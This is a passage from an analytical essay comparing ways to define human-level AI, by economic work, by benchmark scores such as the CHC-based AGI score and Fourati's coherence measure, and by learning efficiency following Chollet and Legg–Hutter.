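| Success rate | None given | None given | None given |
| Availability | Feasible | Feasible within a year of effort | Commercially available |
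| Year | None given | 2020, for the weights | 2025, for human performance |

The Forecasting Research Institute's version is the most complete of the three, and in one respect the hardest to satisfy, because a single occupation can block it. A system that outperformed the best tenth of professionals in every occupation except translation, for example, would not count. Even this definition gives no weights to the tasks within an occupation, so two judges could agree about the system's performance on every task a translator does and still disagree about whether it had reached 90 per cent.

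### Ten tasks and four jobs

A hypothetical insurance office has four employees, who each work 40 hours a week. The call handler and the clerk each earn $20 an hour, the adjuster $50 and the manager $80. Together they do ten tasks, and a new system matches them at eight.

| Task | Who does it | Hours a week | Weekly pay | System passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log calls | Handler | 16 | $320 | Yes |
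| Answer questions about policies | Handler | 16 | $320 | Yes |
| Enter claims | Clerk | 18 | $360 | Yes |
| Check documents | Clerk | 18 | $360 | Yes |
| Estimate repair costs | Adjuster | 10 | $500 | Yes |
| Write reports | Adjuster | 6 | $300 | Yes |
| Schedule staff | Manager | 4 | $320 | Yes |
| Track the budget | Manager | 6 | $480 | Yes |
| Investigate suspicious claims | Clerk (4 hours), adjuster (24 hours) | 28 | $1,280 | No |
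| Negotiate disputed claims | Handler (8 hours), manager (30 hours) | 38 | $2,560 | No |

Suppose "human-level" means doing more than half of the work. The system passes if we count tasks (80 per cent) or hours (94 out of 160, or 59 per cent). It fails if we count wages, because the eight tasks it can do account for $2,960 of a $6,800 wage bill, or 44 per cent. If a job counts only when the system can do all of its tasks, it can do none of the four jobs, since everyone in the office either negotiates or investigates.

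Weighting by wages lowers the score here because well-paid people do most of the work in the two hard tasks. In the real economy, it could also raise the score. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, scores about 19,000 O\*NET tasks on features such as how much they depend on tacit knowledge, and finds that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed to automation. Exposure is high in management and science and low in construction and maintenance. If automation follows that pattern, machines could do a larger share of work when it is measured by wages than by number of tasks.

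Now suppose the office rearranges its work. The clerk's suspicious claims go to the adjuster and the handler's disputes go to the manager, while the system does everything it can. The adjuster then has 28 hours of work a week and the manager 38, so the office no longer needs the clerk or the handler. The system has replaced two of the four workers, even though it could not do any of the four jobs. This assumes that handing over a case takes no extra work, though in practice it often does. But the example shows that an employer can divide a job's tasks among the system and other workers, so "can it do the job?" and "can it replace the worker?" may have different answers.

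People often switch from talking about tasks to talking about jobs without noticing. Davidson writes about AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive *tasks*, weighted by economic value. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* describes this as AI that can do 20 per cent of all human *jobs*. In the insurance office, the system can do far more than 20 per cent of the tasks, weighted by wages, but it can't yet do any of the jobs.

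Studies of employment differ in the same way. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) contrasts studies that score whole occupations with later studies that score tasks. Frey and Osborne, who scored occupations, estimated that 47 per cent of US workers are in occupations at high risk from computers. One task-based estimate is that 80 per cent of US workers have jobs in which language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks. These figures measure different things and are not interchangeable. A high score for a job also doesn't mean that machines will take over that much of it. General paediatricians have an exposure of 48 per cent in the 2023 index, but this is a weighted score for where AI might speed up their work, and it doesn't show whether a clinic could manage with fewer of them.

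### Where cognitive work ends

Most of these definitions leave out physical tasks, which assumes that physical and cognitive tasks can be separated. Melanie Mitchell disputes this in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where she lists "Intelligence is all in the brain" among the fallacies of AI research. She cites neuroscience findings that the brain structures behind thought are closely linked to those for sensing and movement. Other work in psychology and linguistics suggests that many abstract concepts, perhaps all, rest on physical, body-based models, which show up in everyday metaphors such as "prices rise". If she is right, a list of purely cognitive tasks covers only part of a single ability.

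*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which describes a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The paper argues that this is not really general because it seems to exclude physical tasks like locomotion.

Davidson separates the cognitive tasks within each job from the pure physical labour. His report for Open Philanthropy defines a cognitive task as any part of the workflow that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan, and deciding what to do from second to second.

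Defining human-level AI by the work it can do answers part of Mitchell's objection, because it does not require deciding beforehand whether thought needs a body. Her evidence is about how people think, and a machine might do the same work in another way. If a machine without a body cannot grasp certain things, it will fail the tasks that depend on them, and those failures will count against it under the definition.

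The boundary between cognitive and physical work is still a problem, because Davidson counts much more as cognitive than most people would expect. On his account, deciding how to move a wrench from second to second is cognitive work. A robot's control software makes those decisions, so clumsy control is a cognitive failure. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition excludes plumbing entirely because it is a mainly physical occupation. A system that did excellent desk work but could not control a wrench well could therefore be AGI under the institute's definition but not under Davidson's, although both he and the institute say they leave out physical labour.

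Splitting a job also makes the weights harder to set, because the parts often have no separate price. Customers pay a plumber for a working tap, not separately for the thinking. Davidson estimates that AI able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks would be worth about $10 trillion a year, but says this is a bit high, partly because many of the tasks include physical labour.

Including physical tasks would not solve everything either. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* discusses a definition used on the forecasting site Metaculus that includes robotics. Because robotics is behind, that definition could be harder to meet than one based on remote work. But an AI could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs, because the definition doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas. It seems better to list the tasks and say which part of each the machine has to do than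 to rely on the word "cognitive" or on one robotic test.

### Whether "human" names a level

Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no fixed reference point. People differ in ability, culture, education and the tools they have, and there is no agreed way to combine their skills into one standard. Majumdar calls the phrase a sociological comparison, unfit for a theoretical definition. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) adds that if a human-level system failed at a task, its makers could reasonably reply that most people fail at it too.

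The standard also changes over time. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that schoolchildren who learn basic programming or pass calculus do what was out of the question for people a few hundred years ago. He does not think this makes them more intelligent; people have accumulated knowledge and now learn different things.

These objections are good ones against the bare word "human", but much weaker against "the 90th-percentile professional in this occupation, performing as in 2025". An employer who wants to know whether software can replace its accountants is making a sociological comparison and does not need a standard that applies to all possible minds. Variation among people is a reason to name a percentile and a population.

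Two difficulties remain even then. The percentiles apply task by task, so a machine that met the standard on every task would be far more versatile than any single person, like one that passed Nilsson's full employment test. It is also unclear which tools the person may use. The survey definition of HLMI requires the machines to be "unaided" but sets no such condition for the workers. If accountants get faster because they use AI, a human baseline updated every year will rise with each new model, and the machine will in effect have to beat a person working with its predecessor. Fixing the baseline at 2025 human performance prevents this, but it would still include the work of some professionals who were already using AI.

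### Why a list of tasks expires

The work people are paid to do changes as machines take over some of their tasks. In the insurance office, once the clerk and the handler have gone, the remaining staff only investigate and negotiate, and the system can do neither. If someone draws up a new list from the tasks staff now do, the system's score drops from 80 per cent to zero, even though the system has not changed.

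The wider economy works in a similar way. When a machine makes a task cheap, people tend to spend a smaller share of their income on it and a larger share on whatever still needs human labour. Economists call this the Baumol effect, and Davidson expects it to reduce the share of GDP that goes to tasks after AI automates them. If a definition weighted tasks by the wages people were paid for them at the time of measurement, each task would soon stop counting as paid human work after machines took it over. AI might then never reach a threshold of 90 per cent of paid human work, however many tasks it automated.

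New tasks also appear, such as monitoring AI systems, which Hernández-Orallo mentions. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* summarises Acemoglu and Restrepo's economic model, in which workers' share of income depends on whether new tasks for people arise faster than machines take over old ones.

Davidson fixes his weights at 2020 values so that the standard stays the same, though he acknowledges that the economy has no fixed set of tasks and that AI will help introduce new ones. A list tied to one year is better for a forecast or a bet because both sides know what they are predicting. But if a machine meets the 2020 standard in 2045, employers will still have to find out whether it can do the work people are doing by then.

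## The case for defining it by a test or a score

If human-level AI is defined by the work it can do, a test is only evidence about a much wider range of tasks. When a system passes but is bad at most jobs, the test was misleading and the system is not human-level. If human-level AI is defined by the test, that system is still human-level because it passed, and a critic can only argue that people should have chosen a different test.

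Defining human-level AI by a test score is much like defining adulthood by age. Legislators care about maturity, but most countries decide who may vote by date of birth, because anyone can check a date and nobody has to assess each voter's judgement. The rule excludes some sensible 17-year-olds and admits some foolish 40-year-olds, but people put up with this because the rule gives the same answer whoever applies it. The comparison is imperfect, because a company can train a model for a test, while a person can do nothing to reach voting age sooner.

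### What a fixed test can settle

A fixed test gives people something definite to argue about. Two people who disagree about whether a model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work may be considering different tasks, weighting them differently or comparing the model with different people, and may never find out where they differ. If they disagree about a test score instead, they can rerun the test and compare the answers one by one. They may find that the examiner marked an answer wrongly, or that the model fails when someone rewords the question. In either case, they can calculate how much the score changes.

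Publishing a test in advance also makes it harder to move the threshold after seeing the results. *A Definition of AGI* opens by complaining that the criteria keep shifting as machines master tasks that people once thought required human intellect. A published test would stop sceptics from adding requirements whenever a model met the old ones, and a company from dropping the parts its model failed. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, sees the explicit list of ten capabilities in *A Definition of AGI* as an improvement on the vaguer "wide range" of tasks in DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*.

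### Ten abilities and one score

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors published *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025. They define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Versatility is the breadth of a system's skills and proficiency is their depth. They score a system using tests for each of ten broad abilities drawn from a theory of human intelligence.

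The theory is named after the psychologists Cattell, Horn and Carroll, and psychologists usually call it CHC. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test scores rise and fall together across many people. If people who are good at one kind of memory puzzle also tend to be good at another, psychologists attribute both results to a shared factor. More than a century of such studies has produced a hierarchy of abilities. Dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a string of digits, are at the bottom. Broad abilities, such as working memory, are above them, and a general factor called *g* is at the top. Most major intelligence tests now follow this scheme, at least implicitly.

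Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 per cent of the total, and a system needs 100 per cent to count as AGI. For each ability, the table gives one example of what a system has to do and the marks out of ten for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain | Example of a task or requirement | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top grade in US Advanced Placement exams in at least two sciences | 8 | 9 |
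| Reading and writing | Score at least 4 out of 6 on essays from a graduate admissions test | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve over 90 per cent of the algebra problems in a standard benchmark | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Reach the 90th percentile of people on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall the gist of a short story after 48 hours' worth of other experiences | 0 | 0 |
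| Long-term memory retrieval | Invent answers to fewer than 5 per cent of factual questions, without searching | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat shape cannot fold into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy place as accurately as a person | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | | **27** | **57** |

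An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5 a total of 58 per cent. By either figure, the total roughly doubled in two years. GPT-5 gained seven marks in reasoning and six each in mathematics and hearing, but none in storing new memories.

In the memory tests, testers have to start a new session before asking what a system remembers, and they switch off tools such as internet search. This stops the system from keeping everything in one very long conversation or looking facts up. The paper calls these common workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strength in one area to hide a weakness in another. Under a definition by work they would be acceptable, just as an employer accepts a clerk who relies on good notes. The paper responds that long conversations do not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, the system would also fail those tasks under a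 definition by work, but someone would have to test it on them to find out.

The project page for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026. The score of 57 per cent is therefore a year old and a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. Newer scores may be missing partly because people have to do much of the grading. The paper specifies tasks, not a fixed set of questions, and usually treats a high score on an existing benchmark as necessary but not sufficient. Anyone can grade a system with the best tests available at the time, so two graders may arrive at different totals. Leaving the questions open makes it harder for a company to train for them, but it also makes the scores less repeatable, and repeatability is the main reason to define human-level AI by a test.

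### Human-level, but not economy-level

*A Definition of AGI* says it is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI". It tests abilities that well-educated people often have, and leaves out specialised knowledge that employers pay for. It does not claim to predict automation. The paper uses a separate term, "Replacement AI", for machines that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. It also distinguishes general intelligence from commercial success, since a product like the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

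An advantage of this definition is that a machine only has to match one versatile person, whereas definitions by work can require it to be a lawyer, a geographer and an engineer all at once. But a law firm could not tell from a score of 100 per cent whether the machine could do a lawyer's job, and a machine that did the job very well could still lose marks for a poor sense of rhythm.

The pass mark is also higher than "a well-educated adult" suggests. A system must reach the 90th percentile of a human population to get full marks on the pattern puzzles. Six more marks are for fluency tasks, such as listing uses for a pencil in a minute, and each requires the system to do at least as well as the typical well-educated adult. If "typical" means the median, half of all well-educated adults would miss each of those marks. Someone deaf from birth could not get full marks for auditory processing,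 however capable they were otherwise. The paper describes 100 per cent as representing a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything the test covers. Few people would qualify, so the score is better as a measure of how rounded a system is than as a test of whether it has the abilities of an ordinary graduate.

Aguilera Briones also notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency without making clear whether prompted performance is enough. A system might do every task well when a tester asks, yet never start one by itself. Adding a sentence to the paper could fix this, but the choice of a pass mark is harder to justify.

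### When one ability is missing

The total is an ordinary average, so a high mark in one domain can make up for a low mark in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that human abilities depend on each other, so a system with a severe weakness should score much lower than its average. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and learning needs somewhere to store what is learned. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

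Fourati replaces the average with a family of averages called generalised means. If *s*₁ to *s*₁₀ are the domain scores, written as fractions between 0 and 1, the generalised mean with exponent *k* is:

*M*(*k*) = ((*s*₁^*k* + *s*₂^*k* + … + *s*₁₀^*k*) / 10)^(1/*k*)

When *k* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *k* falls, low scores count for more. At *k* = 0 the formula has no value of its own, so Fourati uses the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together. At *k* = −1 it becomes the harmonic mean, which a single low score can drag down a long way. The coherence score is the average of *M*(*k*) over all exponents from −1 to 1:

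coherence score = ½ ∫ *M*(*k*) d*k*, from *k* = −1 to *k* = 1

For example, suppose a system scores 90 per cent in nine domains and 1 per cent in the tenth. Its harmonic mean is 10 divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all ten domains. The nine strong domains add 10 to that sum and the weak one adds 100, so the result is 10/110, or about 9 per cent. The table shows the other averages, and what happens if the weak domain improves to 10 per cent.

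| Measure | Weak domain at 1% | Weak domain at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*k* = 1) | 81% | 82% |
| Geometric mean (*k* = 0) | 57% | 72% |
| Harmonic mean (*k* = −1) | 9% | 50% |
| Coherence score | 51% | 70% |

The improvement adds about one point to the ordinary average and 19 points to the coherence score. Using the coherence score would therefore give laboratories an incentive to improve a model's worst ability, which seems better than an incentive to improve its best one.

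Fourati gives GPT-4 a coherence score of 7 per cent and GPT-5 24 per cent, using the earlier total of 58 per cent for GPT-5. These figures depend heavily on how the calculation treats a zero. Negative powers of zero are undefined, so Fourati replaces any zero with one in a million. With the current domain scores, this gives GPT-5 about 23 per cent, while replacing the zero with 1 per cent gives about 36 per cent. A short memory test cannot distinguish a success rate of one in a million from one in a hundred, so more than a third of the higher figure depends on an arbitrary choice.

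The result also depends on how finely one divides the abilities. Fourati points out that GPT-5's 70 per cent for reasoning is an average across five skills, and that it scored zero on one of them, adapting to a changed rule. A weighted geometric mean of the five gives 19 per cent. Fourati concludes that 24 per cent is an upper bound. But by the same method, anyone could lower a system's score by dividing its skills until its score on one of them was close to zero.

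Fourati supports the measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and that GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its result on another reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests are not in the same units. Harder puzzles would have lowered the benchmark results without making either model less coherent.

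The objection matters less for the definition than for reports of progress. A system has to score 100 per cent to be AGI. Both the ordinary average and the coherence score reach 100 per cent only when all ten domains do, so a system can't qualify by offsetting weakness in one domain with strength in another. The choice of measure affects how far a system appears to be from AGI, but it would affect which systems qualify only if someone lowered the pass mark to, say, 90 per cent.

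### Whether human factors apply to machines

People who do well on one broad cognitive ability are likely to do better than average on the others. Psychologists can therefore use a fairly short intelligence test to make a reasonable guess about many abilities it doesn't measure.

Doing well on one kind of test is a much less reliable sign of other abilities in a machine than in a person. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, a combination that would suggest a neurological disorder in a person. *A Definition of AGI* accepts that reasoning tests strongly predict people's results on other cognitive tests but may not predict an AI's. It gives each domain the same weight because its authors do not know how important each ability is for a machine.

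There is some evidence that machine abilities also rise together. The paper cites studies which found that many capabilities of AI systems correlate strongly with how much computing was used to train them. But this may only show that models with more training are better at most things, and it does not show that machine abilities divide into the same ten groups as human ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without reference to psychometrics (the science of mental testing), even though that field already has a definition of it. That definition may not suit machines, because psychologists arrived at it by studying differences between people.

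Some parts of the score have no close human equivalent. Generating images and short videos is worth 3 per cent, although people usually need tools to produce a complicated picture. The paper treats the machine's pictures as a proxy for imagination, not a direct analogue of human ability. Aguilera Briones distinguishes between CHC theory, which predates the dispute about AGI, and the later decisions about how to adapt, weight and certify the tests. The theory's long record supports the list of domains, but does not settle whether a model should earn marks for generating a video.

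Human factors are still a reasonable basis for a checklist if the question is whether a machine can do what people can do, whatever is going on inside it. But we can't infer untested abilities from tested ones the way we do with people. A machine that passed would have shown that it could do the tasks on the list, and its users would have to check almost everything else separately.

### How a list of tests ages

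Metaculus defines AGI by lists of tests in two of its best-known questions. One of them asks about "weakly general AI" and requires a single system that can do all of the following:

- pass a typed Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, an annual competition for chatbots
- answer at least 90 per cent of questions that ask, for example, what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that will not fit in a suitcase because it is too large
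- score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 of its rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of play.

The other question is about the "first general AI system" and has harder requirements. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and sound, in which the judges try to expose it as a machine. It must also control a robot well enough to assemble a detailed model car, average at least 90 per cent on a large multiple-choice exam with no subject below 75 per cent, and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

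These tests were sensible choices around 2020, when Metaculus wrote the questions. But the Loebner competition no longer runs. Language models now train on so much web text that they have almost certainly seen more than ten SAT papers, so a strict reading could exclude them however good they are at mathematics. Few companies have a commercial reason to make their main model play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Even if a system could pass all four tests, the question could stay open for years because nobody had tried them all on that system under the right conditions.

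A definition that requires every item on a list also gradually becomes a definition by the hardest item. If models master the exam and the programming problems, the answer to the second question depends on the Turing test and the model car. Assembling a model car was probably not meant to be the essence of general intelligence.

### Saturation, contamination and faulty questions

A test saturates when top scores are so high that it no longer shows which systems are better. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, saturated in little more than a year. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the original 50 problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 in September 2026, and that Epoch declared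 the tier saturated.

If a test defines human-level AI, every model that passes is human-level, so saturation is not strictly a fault. In practice, people stop believing in the test once every new model passes. Anyone who had chosen 90 per cent on FrontierMath as the threshold would now have to call GPT-6 Astra human-level without knowing whether it could organise a meeting, and most people would rather drop the threshold.

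Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, shows why low scores can also mislead. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the organisers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly, so the first results were bound to be poor. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 did best at first, with 8.3 per cent, and that the record had reached 48.4 per cent by 12 February 2026. The rise shows real progress on those questions, but the first score did not mean that models had 8 per cent of human ability.

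Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes the test questions or answers, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. *A Definition of AGI* says that companies sometimes "juice" their results by training on material very similar to the test. It advises evaluators to rephrase the questions or use similar ones. A model that understands a problem should do about as well on the new version, while one that memorised the answer should do worse.

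Faulty questions cause a different kind of error. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) accompanied an update that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. If the answer key is wrong for one question in five, a mathematician who answers every question correctly will score 80 per cent. A system could then reach a threshold of 90 per cent only by giving some of the same wrong answers as the key.

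SWE-bench Verified had both problems. It gives a model real bugs from open-source software to fix and runs automatic checks on the repairs. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit, published in February 2026, which found that leading models had been trained on some of the tasks. Of the 138 tasks that OpenAI examined because models often failed them, at least 59.4 per cent had checks that rejected correct repairs. Those 138 tasks made up 27.6 per cent of the benchmark, so at least 16 per cent of the whole set was faulty.

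The many faults found among the problems that models failed are unsurprising. A question with a wrong answer key looks very hard, because even a model that solves it gets no credit. Choosing questions that models fail, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did, therefore risks keeping faulty questions along with difficult ones, unless experts check the answers carefully.

### Renewing the test

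Supporters of test-based definitions usually reply that testers can replace outdated questions. Epoch corrected FrontierMath, for example, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how the company Artificial Analysis replaced three tests that models had largely mastered in its ten-part Intelligence Index. GPT-5.2 then led the new version with a score of 51.

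Renewal works well for ranking models, because every model can take the new test, but it is more awkward for a definition. If "human-level" meant 90 points on such an index, replacing easy tests with hard ones would move the threshold, and a system could lose its status without changing. Testers could avoid this by giving each new version to a sample of people and setting the pass mark at the same human percentile. "Human-level" would then mean a certain rank among people rather than a test score, and each version of the test would be evidence about whether a system had reached that rank.

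Keeping a test fair also conflicts with keeping it open to challenge. Outsiders can examine a public test question by question, but companies can train on it. Keeping the questions private makes that harder, but then outsiders have to trust whoever holds them. An independent auditor can reduce the problem by checking the questions and answers in confidence, but people who disagree about a score may still have to accept the auditor's word.

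### Google DeepMind's profile of abilities

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, March 2026) uses both human percentiles and independent auditors. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions, which include planning and resisting impulses. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

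Testers first give a system a broad set of private tasks for each faculty, varying the formats so that it can't do well by mastering one style of question. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. Finally, they plot where the system falls among those people on each faculty. They report the ten percentiles separately because an overall score could hide poor planning in a system with a superb memory.

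Burnell and colleagues think that earlier efforts, including *A Definition of AGI*, do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework draws on a wider range of psychology and neuroscience than CHC theory, and has separate categories for attention, metacognition and social cognition. It measures speed across all the faculties, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues make it one of their ten domains. It also tests the whole system, including any built-in tools. That is closer to how people use AI, but it can make it unclear which ability a test measures, because a system that looks up a historical date shows that it can search but may not remember any history.

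The framework does not set a pass mark for AGI. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the human median on all ten faculties would probably do well in many real situations, and would match at least half of the people in the sample. The second claim is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten, so such a system would be more rounded than most of the people it was compared with. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If scores followed a normal distribution and each pair of faculties had a correlation of 0.5, one person in eleven would be.

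When the framework launched, it was a plan for measurement. Its three example profiles were invented, and many of the tests it needs did not exist. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five areas where tests were most lacking. *A Definition of AGI* has weaker human comparisons, but it had already scored two models.

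Burnell and colleagues also say that tests of faculties cannot replace trials of the work a system will do. They expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long jobs, and one with poor social understanding to struggle with people, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate these links. Until then, an insurance office deciding whether a system can handle its claims would learn more from giving it last month's claims than from reading its profile.

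## The case for defining it by the ability to learn

Testing a system on last month's claims shows whether it can handle an insurance office's current work, but not how it would cope if the office began selling a kind of policy that nobody had sold before. A definition based on learning addresses that second situation by requiring the system to learn about as efficiently as people do.

### Buying skill

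In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine, because its makers can give it as much skill as they like. They can build in the necessary knowledge, as IBM's engineers did with Deep Blue, or supply more training data. His extreme case is a program with a large table of situations and the right response to each. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar one in the table and copies the response. With unlimited data, it could master any video game without getting any better at learning new ones.

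OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game *Dota 2*, is one of his real examples. It trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. But it could only play a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. The same inference fails for machines. Deep Blue, for example, got its ability from its engineers. Chollet gives the credit for such a program to the people who wrote it, and thinks the program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

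### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. For a single task, his measure is roughly:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

He measures the last three quantities against the shortest program that would do the task well enough.

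- Priors are the share of that program's information that the system has before training.
- Experience is the relevant information that the system receives in training and did not already have. Repetition costs a fast learner nothing, but counts against a slow learner that needs it.
- Generalisation difficulty is how much someone would have to add to the system's starting knowledge, and to the simplest program that handles every training example, to get a program that also handles new cases.

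Chollet illustrates the last of these with points on a line. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If −0.1 is also "true", that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. When the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on all the new cases, the difficulty is zero and solving the task is no evidence of intelligence.

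The full measure weights each task by how much people value it, then averages over the possible courses of training and over all the tasks in a chosen range. For human-like intelligence, that range is the tasks people can learn.

For example, imagine two systems that each settle 95 per cent of travel insurance claims correctly and start with a fifth of the information the task requires. The heavily trained system studies two million old claims, which cover nearly every situation it will meet, so its experience is 0.7 and the generalisation difficulty is 0.1. The quick learner gets the policy booklet and 200 claims and has to work out the rest, so its experience is 0.3 and the difficulty is 0.5. Since their skill is equal, we can compare the rest of the formula. The heavily trained system scores 0.1/(0.2 + 0.7), or about 0.11, and the quick learner scores 0.5/(0.2 + 0.3), or 1.

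These figures are invented, but the difference would matter in practice if the company started to insure pets. The quick learner might need only another booklet and a few hundred claims, while the heavily trained system would need a huge number of pet claims that do not exist yet. The difference would not matter to a company that will only ever insure travel. Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people only want a system to do a particular task.

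He doesn't present his definition as the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, treats efficient learning as one sign of intelligence but suggests that the everyday notion may cover more. That seems right, but it matters little here, since a definition of human-level AI can be useful without capturing everything people mean by "intelligent".

### A measure over every possible environment

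Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, had already proposed a formal measure with Marcus Hutter in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They start from the idea that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn it into a formula:

Υ(π) = ∑ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in *E*

- Υ(π) is the universal intelligence of the agent π. An agent is anything that chooses its next action from what it has seen and done so far.
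- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- *K*(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
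- 2^(−*K*(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

Deep Blue does extremely well in one fairly complex environment and badly almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude agent that records which actions have led to reward would score higher, because this method gets some reward in nearly every environment.

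Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because that requires knowing the length of the shortest program that describes each environment. To confirm that a program is the shortest, one has to rule out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell which of those will ever finish running. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. Testers could use a sample of environments and a measure of complexity that also counts running time, as Legg and Hutter suggest, but the result would depend on which sample and which measure they chose. Chollet's formula cannot be calculated exactly either, because it also relies on the lengths of shortest programs.

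The weights are debatable too. Legg and Hutter justify them with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. A more basic problem for a definition of *human-level* AI is that the ability to run a hospital would add almost nothing to an agent's score, however much people cared about it, because a hospital takes a very long program to describe.

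Chollet avoids this by considering only tasks that matter to people. Unlike Legg and Hutter, he also marks a system down for what its makers gave it. Their agents do have to learn, since they aren't told at the start which environment they are in. But an agent with built-in strategies for thousands of simple environments would collect rewards sooner than one that had to discover those strategies, so it would score higher. Under Chollet's measure, the same built-in strategies would lower the agent's score.

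### Where learning and work come apart

Neither measure requires a particular architecture. Legg and Hutter place no limits on how an agent works inside, and allow it to be a person pressing buttons. Chollet's definition covers anything that can produce programs for a task and update itself, whether it trains neural networks or searches for programs directly. He recommends some designs to researchers, but his definition doesn't require them. His measure depends on a system's history, though, so an observer who sees only the system's present behaviour cannot apply it.

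Definitions based on learning and on work can still classify the same machine differently. A machine that does every job in today's economy as well as the people who do it, but can't learn new skills, meets any definition based on current jobs and fails one based on learning. Another machine might start with no trade but learn any trade as fast as a bright school-leaver. A definition based on learning would count it as human-level even before it could do the work an employer needs.

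Legg and Hutter describe a similar disagreement about whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. Children adapt quickly but make mistakes that an adult would avoid. Legg and Hutter trace the disagreement to whether someone has to deal with a problem immediately, after a short period of learning, or eventually. They regard immediate success as a matter of experience and note that eventual success may come simply from making many guesses, which leaves the speed of learning as the sign of intelligence.

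### ARC-AGI as a test of learning

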